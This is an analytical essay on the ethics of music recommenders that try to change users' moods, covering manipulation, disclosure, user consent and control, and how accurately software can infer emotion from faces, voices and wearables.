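Disclosing that a recommender is trying to change users' moods clears it of manipulation only if influence must be hidden to count as manipulation, and even then the disclosure must be thorough. Susser and colleagues say that merely notifying people isn't enough, because they need to know who is influencing them, by what strategy and for what purpose. People also stop noticing technology they use every day, so a notice that a user read in January may do little by June, and a sentence in the terms of service would do even less.

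Klenk argues that people can be manipulated even when they fully understand how they are being influenced. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online advertising who hasn't planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her decision. Music may be even harder to resist, since knowing why a song is playing doesn't stop its rhythm from affecting the body. Klenk also sees a problem with defining manipulation as hidden influence. If discovering the influence ended the manipulation, victims who could have discovered it would seem partly to blame, and governments might educate the public instead of restraining the companies.

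Still, disclosure helps Tom. Once he knows what the service is doing, he can take it into account and ask for other music. That removes the wrong of secrecy, provided that he can easily switch the feature off. But it is still wrong for the company to use his grief to lengthen his listening, even if it admits doing so.

### Harmless manipulation

A supporter might concede that the service manipulates Tom but deny that this matters much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Shlomo Cohen argued in a 2025 book that manipulation is not even typically bad. People use it to smooth over awkwardness, for example by soothing someone's insecurities through non-rational means. Cheering up a sad man with music looks much the same.

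Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. On their view, opponents of mood-regulating recommendation can't conclude that a service made a user less autonomous just because it manipulated them.

Manipulation can support a person's own choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a woman who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner. When she is tempted to go back, a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend seems justified, but it would have been better to find an honest way to help her. The entry also covers Massimo Renzo's 2025 argument that paternalistic manipulators impose an end on people, even if that end is their own happiness, because they don't leave them free to choose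 whether and how to pursue it.

Tom's service has an honest alternative, which counts heavily against it. The friend may have had only minutes and no other method that would work, but a music service can ask "Would you like something cheerful?" and wait for an answer. Tom's sadness isn't so urgent that the service has to skip the question, so it has little excuse for harming him, even if the harm is small.

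### What unpleasant feelings are for

Even if the service asks and Tom agrees, some opponents would still object, because he may have good reason to be sad. In another 2025 book, summarized in the same encyclopedia entry, Noggle argues that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, which can be either faulty states of mind or choices people make against their own better judgement. If Tom's father has just died and Tom had decided to ring his sister about the funeral, an evening of cheerful music might lead him to make both kinds of mistake. The objection to losing useful sadness doesn't depend on manipulation, though, because Tom could make the same mistakes with a playlist he chose himself.

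Noggle explained in 1996 how an unpleasant emotion can be right for a situation. Emotions such as anger and sadness are appropriate only when a person wants something to be the case and correctly believes that it isn't, and each emotion has further conditions. In one of his examples, Mary is forced to cancel a picnic she planned with Peter and Paul. Peter has reason to be sad but not to be angry with her. Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her anyway.

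Emotions also direct attention. Noggle takes this idea from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who held that emotions determine which facts people notice and which questions they ask. Fear makes someone attend to an approaching tornado, and guilt keeps bringing a person's thoughts back to what they did, which often leads them to apologize.

A story by Atabey and colleagues illustrates how music might interrupt a family argument. Theodor comes home tired and finds his teenage daughter Irma playing a song at full volume. He shouts at her and sends her to her room, she shouts that she hates him, and four-year-old Lina starts to cry. Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, analyses the stress in all three voices. It plays Mozart to calm Theodor, a song in Irma's room to suit her mood, and Julie Andrews for Lina, and the house is soon peaceful.

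Nobody has apologized. If Theodor had stayed uncomfortable for another ten minutes, he might have gone upstairs to talk to Irma and picked up the crying child. The Mozart may have made him calm enough to do these things well, or so calm that he no longer felt the need to do them. Alexa's measure of success, less stress in the voices, would be the same in both cases.

People also choose unpleasant feelings, and Deezer's "Melancholy" and Netflix's "Scare Me" cater to them. Someone about to phone a landlord over a withheld deposit may want to stay angry until the call is over. A system that treats every unpleasant feeling as a problem would work against these people.

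The objection applies better to emotions, which can suit the facts or fail to, than to moods. If Tom is gloomy because he slept badly, he learns nothing about his life from the gloom and loses nothing when a system lifts it. Even appropriate grief doesn't have to fill every hour, and a widow who laughs at a comedy hasn't misjudged her loss. One cheerful playlist therefore does her little harm, but a system that responded to every sign of sadness for months might keep her from ever thinking the loss through.

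### Aiming for the appropriate mood

A designer could respond by making the system aim for the mood that suits the user's situation rather than the most pleasant one. It would leave Theodor uneasy for a while but lift a gloom that came from lack of sleep. This attractive idea answers the complaint that such systems aim only for pleasure, but it requires knowledge that no mood sensor can provide.

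Shakespeare's Othello, one of Noggle's main examples, shows why. Iago convinces Othello that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful, and Othello becomes jealous. A perfect analysis of Othello's voice would detect his jealousy but not that Desdemona is faithful, which is what makes the jealousy inappropriate. Similarly, two listeners might both register a valence of −0.6 and an arousal of −0.3, one because a brother has died and the other because she has misread a text message. Only the first has a reason for the feeling, and more accurate sensors wouldn't detect that difference.

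To tell them apart, a system would need information about what had happened and what each listener cared about. Access to messages and calendars might supply some of this, but it would considerably reduce listeners' privacy. The system would also need a standard for which mood each situation warrants. Noggle admits that reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, or for shame or mere regret, and he doubts that any objective standard exists. A company that aimed for the appropriate mood would have to decide, for example, how long a widow should grieve, and apply that decision to millions of people.

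Software that can hold a conversation could ask what had happened and might handle the clear cases sensibly, but the listener would then be supplying the facts and most of the judgement. A more modest design would not try to change strong unpleasant feelings unless the user asked. It would not have to judge anyone's grief, but it would fail to help people who are too low to ask, for whom supporters make their strongest case.

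### Nudges that keep adjusting

The third objection is about control over time. In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2017) starts from the ordinary nudge, a change in how options are presented that predictably affects people's choices without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. Putting salad in front of the lasagne is a nudge. Yeung's example of a fixed nudge is a speed hump, which slows every vehicle that crosses it, including ambulances.

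Yeung contrasts a speed hump with navigation in Google Maps. Drivers can ignore a suggested turn, but the software then uses live traffic data to calculate a new route from their new position. She calls such a continuously updated, personal nudge a hypernudge. The system learns from the individual's behaviour and from trends across the population, and it sends data back to the company, which can use it for other purposes.

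A mood-regulating recommender could work in the same way. If Tom skips a cheerful song, the system tries a gentler one. It might also learn that people who skip at that hour respond well to piano, while the company keeps a record of what changed Tom's mood and when. He can refuse any song, but each refusal helps the system choose the next one. Yeung argues that notice and consent don't adequately answer concerns about hypernudges. One reason to agree is that Tom can only consent to the system as it is when he signs up, and it may later behave quite differently.

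The comparison with Google Maps also supports the case for mood-regulating recommendation. Drivers choose their own destinations, and most are glad when the software reroutes them after a mistake. If Tom has asked to be calm by eleven, constant adjustment may be good service. So the adjustment matters less than who sets the goal. A further danger, on Yeung's analysis, is that a hypernudge can change the goal as well as the steps towards it.

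Suppose Tom sets his target arousal at −0.5, but the system detects that he listens longer when the music is a little livelier, so it raises the target by 0.05 a week. After six weeks the target is −0.2, and he goes to bed less calm than he wanted without noticing any of the weekly changes. A designer can prevent this by letting the system adjust the songs but never the target. This restriction addresses much of Yeung's worry about drift, though it doesn't limit what the company does with the data.

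### Institutions that shape feeling

*Mind Invasion*, by the philosopher Jan Slaby (2016), is about slower changes. Slaby thinks research on how objects and places support feeling has concentrated on people who pick up a tool for their own purposes, such as the woman with her handbag. Institutions also shape the feelings of the people who enter them. Slaby imagines an intern at a large company who finds her colleagues' enthusiasm, humour and readiness to work long hours strange. A few years later, as a regular employee helping a new intern, she briefly sees how thoroughly she has absorbed all three.

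Slaby calls this mind invasion when the change both goes discernibly against the person's earlier orientations and is bad for their flourishing in the long run. Stephan and Walter, in *Mind invasion*, extend the idea to online interactions and to settings that mix online and offline life.

An employer could use a mood-regulating recommender to get workers to accept poor conditions sooner. For example, a call centre might play energetic music through workers' headsets whenever they sound frustrated. The workers may be frustrated because the centre is short of staff. If the music works, they complain less, and their employer gets a more cheerful workforce without hiring anyone. After a year, the workers may think of frustration as a personal failing that the music helps them correct.

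At home, Tom can cancel a subscription far more easily than the workers can leave their jobs, and no colleagues expect him to be cheerful. If he feels calmer and likes it, neither of Slaby's conditions holds. The objection is therefore much stronger against mood regulation at work, or in a school or prison, than against a private playlist. But it may not cover some of the people who are easiest to shape. A child who grows up with such a system has few earlier orientations for it to go against, so the system could form her habits of feeling without meeting Slaby's first condition.

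### When a machine names the feeling

A system that infers a person's mood has to describe it, and the person may adopt that description in place of their own. Tom might say that he is disappointed in himself for missing his father's last birthday, while the service records only "sad". The label is true but leaves out what the feeling is about, which could help him decide what to do. If an app tells him every evening that he is "sad" or "stressed", he may start to describe himself in those words and stop looking for better ones.

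A wrong label can also become true because the system acts on it. Suppose Tom is only tired, but the system classifies him as sad and plays melancholy songs to match. After half an hour he does feel sad. If the app then asks how he feels, he will say "sad", and the system will count its original guess as correct. Neither Tom nor the company can tell from this record that the guess was wrong and that the songs made him sad.

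People can misjudge their own feelings, and a friend who says "you sound exhausted" may be the first to notice what is wrong. An app's estimate could help in the same way, particularly for people who find it hard to put their feelings into words. But few apps could explain an estimate when asked, as a friend could, so the estimate is harder to argue with. A machine's reading may also seem more objective than a friend's remark even when it is less accurate.

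This worry complicates the case for disclosure. If the service hides its label, Tom doesn't know why his mood has changed, which is the harm that Susser and colleagues describe. Seeing the label would help him understand the service, but he may also adopt its description of him. The service can reduce this problem by asking Tom how he feels before it shows him any estimate, and by using his answer when the two disagree.

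## The view that the user must name the mood and the goal

The speaker would have met most of the objections to Tom's cheerful playlist if it had asked him how he felt and how he wanted to feel. The middle position in the dispute requires such questions. It allows software to shift a person's mood if that person starts it, states both the present mood and the desired one, can see and change what it chooses, and can switch it off. The nurse's rule for bad evenings meets these conditions, but Tom's speaker does not, because it detected sadness in his voice and acted on it without asking him.

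In *Ethical and legal considerations of mood enhancement technology*, Kamenjasevic (2024) finds that scholars disagree about how such technology affects autonomy. Some think it threatens autonomy, for example by nudging people to act in ways they typically wouldn't. Others think that respecting autonomy means respecting people's choice to use it. A third group rejects any single standard and considers how much a particular person values autonomy in a particular setting. The middle position accepts the worry about nudging and tries to address it by setting conditions. Scholars who judge case by case might let people waive some of those conditions. For example, a man may insist on choosing the music for his father's funeral but not care who picks it while he washes the dishes.

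### What each condition protects

Requiring users to start the process protects them from influence they never agreed to. It also lets them choose the timing, so the software can't calm people who want to stay angry or nervous for a while.

Having users state their present mood protects their own description of what they feel, which a machine's label might otherwise replace. It also protects their privacy, because the software has less need to monitor them. Hasan and Bunescu list signals that mood-aware systems can use instead of a stated mood, including changes in how long someone browses, a sustained rise in skin conductance and long spells of rain.

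A recommender needs to ask about the user's goal separately from their mood. *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input* (Zeng, 2025) describes a system that picks songs near one point on a plane of valence and energy (arousal). The thesis sometimes calls that point the user's mood and sometimes the desired mood. A tense listener who marks "tense" will get tense songs, and one who marks "calm" will get calm songs, but the system can't determine whether either wanted a change. In Zeng's experiment, participants rated one recommendation chosen for a mood and one from a baseline system, without knowing which was which. They rated the mood-based recommendations significantly higher, which is evidence that stating a mood helps people get songs they like, but the ratings didn't measure whether anyone's mood changed.

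Being able to see and change the choices protects the user from mistakes and from the kind of gradual drift that left Tom less calm each week. Some research systems already allow much of this. Hasan and Bunescu's survey describes MoodPlay, which shows a two-dimensional map of moods that the user can explore, and a recipe recommender with sliders for six aspects of mood. A list of upcoming songs would not be enough, because Tom could look at every title in his playlist and still miss that the target had moved.

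He would also need to know how closely the software follows the target. Zeng's formula gives a song at distance *D* from the named mood a weight of exp(−*D*/*k*), and the chance of picking that song is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A larger *k* makes distance matter less. Zeng illustrates the formula with *k* = 5, on a plane whose axes run from 0 to 1. If a listener names the centre, the farthest possible song is 0.71 away and has 87% of the weight of a perfect match, so the choice is close to random. With *k* = 0.1, the same song would have less than a thousandth of that weight. A service with a large *k* could therefore ask for a mood and display it correctly, but hardly use it to choose songs.

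The off switch lets the user stop for reasons the other conditions don't cover, including a change of mind the user can't explain. It should stop the collection of mood data as well as the music, or the system will keep adding to the record of a user who has withdrawn.

### What listeners say they want

Lowe-Brown and colleagues (2024) showed 22 Australian users of streaming services a video of MoodDJ, an imagined Spotify feature, and interviewed them about it. Eighteen said they would probably use it, and nine were not entirely comfortable giving Spotify the data it would need. At least five must therefore have been willing to use the feature despite their discomfort. Their agreement would count as consent on most sign-up screens, even though it would be reluctant.

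The interviewees also had concerns about control, dependence and stigma. The conditions address control directly but do much less about dependence. A listener might start the software every night, name both moods, check every song and still become unable to settle without it. Being able to turn it off would then be little help, because the listener would no longer want to.

Asking users to name their mood and goal can itself contribute to stigma. An app that asks every evening what mood the user would prefer may suggest that the present one needs correcting. Kamenjasevic reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee discussed a similar fear in 2015, that mood-enhancing technology could attach a new stigma to feeling sad. A designer could reduce this problem by offering "stay as I am" as an answer.

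The study shows what people thought of MoodDJ as a proposal. It didn't exist yet, so nobody had used it on a bad evening or grown tired of its questions. Lowe-Brown and colleagues also excluded people with a current mental-health diagnosis, for whom both help and mistakes would matter most.

They cite a larger survey, of 200 people, about telling a Spotify chatbot how one feels. Only 23% were receptive and 40% were neutral, while 69% wanted to be able to turn the chatbot off. The survey comes from a master's thesis at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa, *Taking charge of your own music experience* (Marques, 2023). Marques's own summary is more positive, describing most people as open to the chatbot because it would give them a greater sense of control over their music, emotions and well-being. The two accounts agree only if "open" includes the neutral group, for a total of 63%. Marques also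 warns that some Portuguese participants had never used a chatbot, so part of the neutrality may have been unfamiliarity.

The clearest result in either study is that people want an off switch. Support for telling the service how they feel is weaker, which is a problem for a view that requires it. There is also little research, and the University of Cambridge's *Music for mood regulation*, a project that includes work on attitudes to AI, calls the role of technology in this area underexplored.

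### An experiment with a chatbot that asks

Cai, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Listen to Music, Listen to Yourself*, tested a chatbot that met several of the conditions. It asked users to pick one of eight emotions, recall something that had made them happy that day, and then choose a tag such as "Lonely", "Healing" or "Peaceful". It played five songs with that tag, and users could change the tag if the songs didn't suit them. The software didn't automatically match the music to the emotion, so a sad user could ask for happy songs or lonely ones.

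The five-day experiment tested four versions of the chatbot that differed in two features. In the versions with more guidance, the chatbot asked thirty seconds into a song whether it resonated with the listener. In the others, the listener could press a "Resonated" button. Half the versions also showed other listeners' comments about the song. The analysis included 90 Chinese participants, 84 of them aged 30 or under.

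| Version | Times music resonated (25 songs) | Depth of what people wrote (0–2) | Perceived autonomy (1–7) | Perceived usefulness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot asks, with comments | 11.27 | 1.25 | 5.22 | 4.35 |
| Chatbot asks, no comments | 10.70 | 0.77 | 5.61 | 4.74 |
| Button, with comments | 9.08 | 0.96 | 6.13 | 5.20 |
| Button, no comments | 7.18 | 0.89 | 5.77 | 4.98 |

Cai and colleagues treated resonance as a sign of self-awareness, meaning attention to one's own feelings and thoughts. By that measure, the questions increased self-awareness. But people who received them felt less autonomous, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, and found the chatbot less useful by a similar amount. They still felt fairly autonomous, with every group averaging above 5.

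Both findings call for caution. A person who answers a direct question will probably report more resonance than one who has to remember to press a button, even if they felt the same thing. Perceived autonomy was measured with a single questionnaire item because the other items weren't statistically consistent enough. Feeling free also differs from governing oneself, since a question in the middle of a song might annoy listeners and still exercise the capacity for reflection that Dworkin's later account requires.

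All four groups stated an emotion and chose a tag before the music began. The experiment compared ways of asking *during* the songs, so it gives no reason to drop the question at the start. It supports a fairly specific design, in which the software asks once before the music and keeps a button available while it plays.

More people reported a pleasant emotion after each session than before it. The share rose from 74% to 93% on the first day and from 66% to 92% on the last. But the study had no group that listened without a chatbot, and recalling a happy event may have lifted some moods before the first song played.

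### Feelings that people cannot or will not name

The middle position relies on people to report their moods, and sometimes they can't or won't. One of Cai and colleagues' participants said that some emotions were "subtle and difficult to describe accurately or made me feel ashamed". Someone who can't find the right word may pick the nearest one on the list, and someone who is ashamed may know the right word but choose another. The same participant was unsure how well the system protected privacy, which is another reason to give a bland answer.

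Practice seems to make description easier. Another participant had plenty of thoughts at first but didn't know how to write them down, and learned how by reading other listeners' comments. A third said that the daily task trained them to put abstract feelings into words. An app that asks people to describe their moods might therefore teach them some of what Latoya learned by choosing her own songs.

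The harm from a wrong answer about mood depends on the method. Suppose a listener who is actually tense, at valence −0.6 and arousal +0.7, marks herself as gloomy, at −0.6 and −0.4. Software that follows the iso principle will begin with slow, bleak songs that don't fit her state, but she can hear the mismatch and correct her answer. Software that goes straight to calm music doesn't use her reported mood, so her mistake doesn't affect what it plays. A wrong goal is more serious because the system will then choose all its music to produce a state she doesn't want.

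The view seems to ask for slightly too much. If the software doesn't need the user's present mood, requiring it only creates a sensitive record and gives the user a reason to feel ashamed. A person should be able to say "something calm, please" and keep the reason private. Requiring the goal is easier to defend, because otherwise the company chooses it. The alternative to asking about the present mood is to infer it, and the accuracy of inference is disputed.

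Some people can't name their mood or a goal. A strict version of the view would deny the software to a person with advanced dementia, which seems too harsh. A caregiver who knows the person could set the goal and stay in the room, ready to stop the music at any sign of distress. The caregiver must be present because the listener can't question the goal or turn the music off.

### How often to ask

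Questions interrupt the activity they are meant to improve. If an app asks for a mood after every third song, and songs last about three and a half minutes, a listener will face eleven questions in two hours. The questions would also disturb someone trying to fall asleep.

Voluntary reporting avoids the interruption but tends to decline over time. With the plain button and no comments, Cai and colleagues' participants reported resonance an average of 2.32 times on the first day and 0.82 times on the fifth. When the chatbot asked, again without comments, the average fell only from 2.30 to 2.13. These participants had volunteered and were paid for finishing the study, so ordinary subscribers would probably stop reporting sooner, leaving the software with old information.

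*NoRe* (2025), a study of software that composes music from people's journal entries, reports that participants wanted different amounts of control, but that none of them wanted to write a song description from scratch. The study recommends letting users specify a goal for regulating their emotions, along with details such as genre and lyrics, but keeping this input optional so that it doesn't become a burden. The software would interpret the journal entry and make the remaining musical decisions.

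Making the question about the goal optional fits the middle position if the software doesn't try to change the mood of users who skip it. It could play them their usual music instead. If it treats a blank answer as permission to choose a target mood, the question protects only the people who answer it.

### When consent becomes a default

A rule that someone sets once can run for years. A year after setting hers, the nurse may have changed jobs or stopped minding the bleak album, but the app will still steer her towards calm whenever she marks her mood as low. Marking her mood starts the software, so she meets the condition about starting it, but she may no longer think of doing so as a request.

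One remedy is to let the rule expire. The app might prompt her every three months to say whether she wants to keep it, and show her how often it ran and how often she pressed stop. Four questions a year is a small burden. If she doesn't reply, the rule should lapse, because losing a rule she wanted affects one evening, while keeping one she didn't want can affect her indefinitely.

Renewing the rule can become as thoughtless as the original habit, so the app should ask about it on a quiet morning instead of late at night. The record of how often she stopped the music matters more than the wording of the question, because it gives her a reason to reconsider. If she stopped the music on nine of the last ten evenings, the rule clearly no longer serves its purpose, and the app could suggest deleting it before the three months end.

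### A request for sadder music

Suppose Ines has marked her mood as low on most evenings for six weeks. Tonight she opens the app, marks a valence of −0.7 and asks for something sadder than last night's playlist. She started the software, named her mood and goal, and can see the songs and turn them off, so recommending sadder music is acceptable under the middle position as stated.

She may have good reasons for choosing sad songs. If her marriage has just ended, they might comfort her, and cheerful ones might feel insulting. But the sad songs might also encourage rumination, the habit of going over one's troubles repeatedly without resolving them, and she may be in no state to notice. The app can't tell which is happening because its data look the same in both cases.

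| The app's response | If the music comforts her | If the music helps to keep her low |
|---|---|---|
| Plays sadder music | She gets what she needed | It adds to the problem at her request |
| Refuses | She loses some comfort | She can find the songs elsewhere, and has no more help than before |
| Secretly plays brighter music | It deceives her and takes away the comfort | It may lift her mood, but it still deceives her |
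| Plays it and offers an alternative or a route to help | She reads a message she didn't need | She has the music and a way to get help, which she may ignore |

Refusing Ines's request is a poor response in either case. It overrides her judgement on very little evidence and does little to protect her, because she can find the same songs on other services. She may also learn to hide her mood, and the app would then lose its only sign that something was wrong. Secretly choosing happier songs would wrong her in the same way it wronged Tom, and it would be worse because she had said what she wanted.

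There is a stronger case for simply complying. Kamenjasevic summarizes a proposal that when a user's safety and freedom conflict, the user's choice should take priority unless the potential harm disproportionately outweighs it. One evening of sad songs is unlikely to reach that threshold. Six weeks of low marks give more reason for concern, though they still fall well short of a diagnosis. Kamenjasevic also asks for particular attention to users' ages, and the same six weeks would justify more concern if Ines were fourteen.

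The best response is to play the music and add an offer. The app could tell her that she has marked her mood as low on most evenings since October, and ask whether she would like a playlist that ends more gently or the details of someone to talk to. This tells her only what she entered and leaves both decisions to her. The app should probably ask once and then wait some weeks, given how Cai and colleagues' participants reacted to repeated prompts. If she has written that she might hurt herself, the app should immediately show her how to get urgent help, which matters much more than whether it also plays the songs.

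Cai and colleagues took precautions of this kind. Participants could contact the research team directly through WeChat if they had a problem. That was feasible for a study that began with 132 people, but it would not be for a service with millions of subscribers. The team also removed listener comments about suicide, depression, bereavement or grief. This was prudent for an experiment, but a permanent filter would keep Ines from seeing comments by the people whose experience was closest to hers.

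The offer reduces privacy because the app must store each evening's answer to detect the sixth week. The app could keep the count on her phone and start it only if she agreed during setup. If it asked her on an ordinary day whether she would want to hear about a long run of low moods, she could decide with a clear head, as the nurse did when she made her rule.

However, nobody asked for the offer that evening, so a strict reading of the middle position would forbid it. The view becomes more plausible if it lets software ask a question, but never change the music, without being invited. The software can then also help people who are too low to ask for anything, whom the condition about starting the software would otherwise exclude.

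## Can a system tell how someone feels?

Ines tells her app how she feels by marking her mood on a grid, but Tom's speaker had only a few seconds of his voice to work from. Developers have built software that estimates feelings from faces, voices, words, bodies and habits. Some of it scores well in tests, but many of those tests are far easier than judging someone's mood during an evening at home, and some don't measure feelings at all.

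### How affect inference works

Developers record signals, such as video of a face or skin conductance. They label each recording, for example as "sad" or "low arousal", and train a model to predict the labels from the signals. Then they test the model on recordings they left out of training.

An emotion-recognition model learns to predict the labels in its training data, and researchers obtain those labels in different ways. Some ask people to pose an expression, or show them a sad film clip and label whatever response follows "sad". Some have observers judge the recordings. Others collect self-reports, as in *Long-Term Variability in Physiological-Arousal Relationships for Robust Emotion Estimation* (2025), in which 24 Japanese-speaking workers answered prompts on an Apple Watch during their normal working day.

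A model can be 90% accurate at recognizing posed expressions, or at predicting what observers would say, and still be wrong about how people feel. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) points out that every measure of emotion rests partly on human judgement, so what scientists call accuracy is agreement between judgements. Self-report comes closest to the feeling, but it depends on people noticing what they feel and being willing to say it, as *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* notes.

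The choice of test recordings matters just as much. In *Emotion Recognition Using Smart Watch Sensor Data*, Quiroz, Geangu and Yong (2018) used film clips or music, both happy and sad, with 50 young adults and had them walk 250 metres wearing a smartwatch. They split each walk into one-second windows and trained a separate model for each person. On average, the best models told "happy" windows from "sad" ones 81% to 89% of the time. When models were tested on someone whose data they had not been trained on, accuracy fell to between 51% and 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

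Even the higher accuracy figures are inflated, because neighbouring windows overlapped by half and a test window could be nearly identical to one used in training. When Quiroz and colleagues held out longer unbroken stretches of walking instead, average accuracy was between 54% and 73%. The labels were also doubtful, because people who watched the sad clip or heard the sad music before walking reported fewer negative feelings after the walk than before the clip or music. The models may have learned to tell one walk from another without detecting sadness.

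An accuracy score also means little unless it is compared with what guessing would achieve. Guessing is right 50% of the time with two equally common classes and 25% with four. If three-quarters of the recordings belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class is right 75% of the time. For feelings rated on a scale, researchers often report a correlation instead, which is 0 if the predictions have no relation to the ratings and 1 if they match perfectly.

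### Faces

Many people believe that a scowl means anger and a pout means sadness, and companies have sold software on that basis. Barrett and colleagues examined the evidence for six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*.

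A system can read anger from a scowl only if angry people scowl often and other people scowl rarely. Barrett and colleagues call these conditions reliability and specificity. They cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people feeling one of the emotions studied made the predicted face only 19% of the time on average. The strength of the expression correlated with the measure of emotion at 0.32. Few studies had recorded how often people made the face without feeling the emotion, so specificity was largely unknown. In one field study, 8 of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match smiled in the way psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight did so while interacting with someone.

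Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than they would by chance. But they conclude that the link varies too much between people, situations and cultures for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face.

The dispute has continued since. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 between an emotion and its complete predicted expression, and 0.23 when they also counted partial expressions. The strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression had a correlation of 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions don't reliably occur with their predicted faces. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It argues that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect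 size in social psychology, and would have been larger if the analysis of happiness had included studies of amusement.

Both sides can be right about the size of the effect, because they use it differently. A psychologist wants to know whether faces and feelings are related across many people, and a correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that they are. But a recommender has to judge one listener at a time. If expressions and feelings both follow bell curves, that correlation lets software put about 60% of people on the correct side of the median, compared with 50% for guessing.

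Some researchers think the six categories are the problem. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used a neural network on 45,231 videos of people reacting in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish the experiences people reported. Software that measures such dimensions might give more information about feelings than software that looks for six standard faces. But even professional actors don't consistently make standard faces. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors responded to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions, and only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately consistent expressions.

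Software can measure facial movements well. *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (2025) describes a model whose judgments of whether a face was smiling matched those of human raters in 90.8% of 10,721 images. The result was almost the same for men and women, for three age groups and for light, medium and dark skin. It is harder to infer from a smile how the person feels.

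That step often fails when people aren't posing. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* cites a validation in which the commercial program AFFDEX was 73% accurate on valence for pictures of posed expressions and 55% for moving faces on video. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), the researchers analysed the moments most likely to alarm passengers, when an automated vehicle with a dynamic driving style met a crossing pedestrian. The emotion recognition software classified 15 of the 24 participants as neutral throughout.

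Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, tested facial emotion recognition in live conversation. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 talked with a humanoid robot in a laboratory and then reported what they had felt. The software's readings of their faces differed significantly from the feelings they reported. People tended to look serious and concentrated even when they were enjoying themselves, which Dragut and colleagues call a "poker face" effect.

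*Emotion-Aware Music Recommendation* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that estimates valence and arousal from a live image of the user's face, compares them with the values of songs in a Spotify dataset, and offers the five closest. But someone choosing music on a phone probably looks much the same whatever they feel, and if a contented listener is frowning at a small screen, the system may well offer gloomy songs.

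Tran and colleagues trained their models on AffectNet, a large collection of face images from the internet. Such collections are standard, and *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) describes pictures and video from the internet as the closest available approximation to real use. This material covers many lighting conditions and angles, but people mostly photograph and post expressive faces. A camera in a living room would mostly record faces that show very little expression.

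### Voices and words

A system can use a person's tone of voice or their words to judge how they feel. The patent behind Tom's imaginary speaker relies on vocal features such as pitch. Words would probably work better, based on a large study conducted in daily life.

For *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (2026), Koch, Harari and colleagues collected 12,285 short smartphone recordings from 934 young American adults, who rated their own feelings at the same time. They tested their models only on people whose recordings they had left out of training. The models' predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for arousal and 0.24 for sadness. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, software with these correlations would put about 62% of recordings on the correct side of the median for contentment and 58% for sadness.

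Most of this information came from what people said. Models that used only traditional measures of tone, such as pitch and rhythm, reached correlations of 0.15 for contentment and 0.11 for arousal. For sadness they gave almost the same prediction for everyone, so Koch and colleagues couldn't calculate a correlation. Tom's pitch would have given a speaker very little information about whether he was sad.

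The participants had also made the task easier than Tom did. He said a few words about music, while Koch and colleagues had asked participants to describe their situation, thoughts and feelings. Predictions generally improved as people spoke for longer, up to about 30 seconds. When the researchers removed words such as "happy" and "angry" from the transcripts, the correlations of their best text models fell by only 0.02 to 0.04, so these models weren't relying only on emotion words, although they did need people to talk about their lives.

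El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, show how much a model's measured performance can depend on who rated the emotion. They trained models on podcast clips rated by observers, then tested them on monologues by speakers who had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means the ratings are identical. A model that used only sound reached 0.48 against observers' ratings of the speakers' arousal, but only 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings.

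The model's ratings matched the speakers' own roughly as well as those of the observers it was trained on. The observers' ratings of arousal didn't agree with the speakers' either, with a score of −0.04. For valence, the observers scored 0.30, and most of the models scored between about 0.26 and 0.34. Training on more observer ratings would probably make a model better at predicting an audience's impression of the speaker, but do little to improve its predictions of how the speaker feels.

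Results were much better when people talked about something that mattered to them. Agreement between one language model's estimates of valence and the speakers' own ratings was 0.8 for the monologues with the greatest personal significance, and close to zero for those with the least. The exact figures need confirming, because El-Tawil and colleagues used the same model to judge significance and checked a random tenth of its judgements for obvious errors. But the pattern makes sense, since a person who describes a divorce for two minutes reveals more about their feelings than one who asks for jazz.

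Software is therefore most likely to identify someone's feelings correctly from conversation. In Dragut and colleagues' experiment, a language model that processed what people had said to the robot was considerably more reliable than the software that analysed their faces. Test results can still mislead, because collections of recorded speech differ in how plainly the words alone reveal the emotion. A model that detects anger in "I'm so angry with you" may miss it in "fine" said through clenched teeth. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely measured this difference between collections.

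### Hearts, skin and brains

Wristbands measure the pulse, and some also measure skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. Both measures respond to arousal. Valence (whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant) is harder to detect, at least in principle, because a person may sweat from delight or dread. A recommender needs to detect valence to decide whether to intervene, since excitement and tension can produce similar readings, and only the tense listener is likely to want to calm down.

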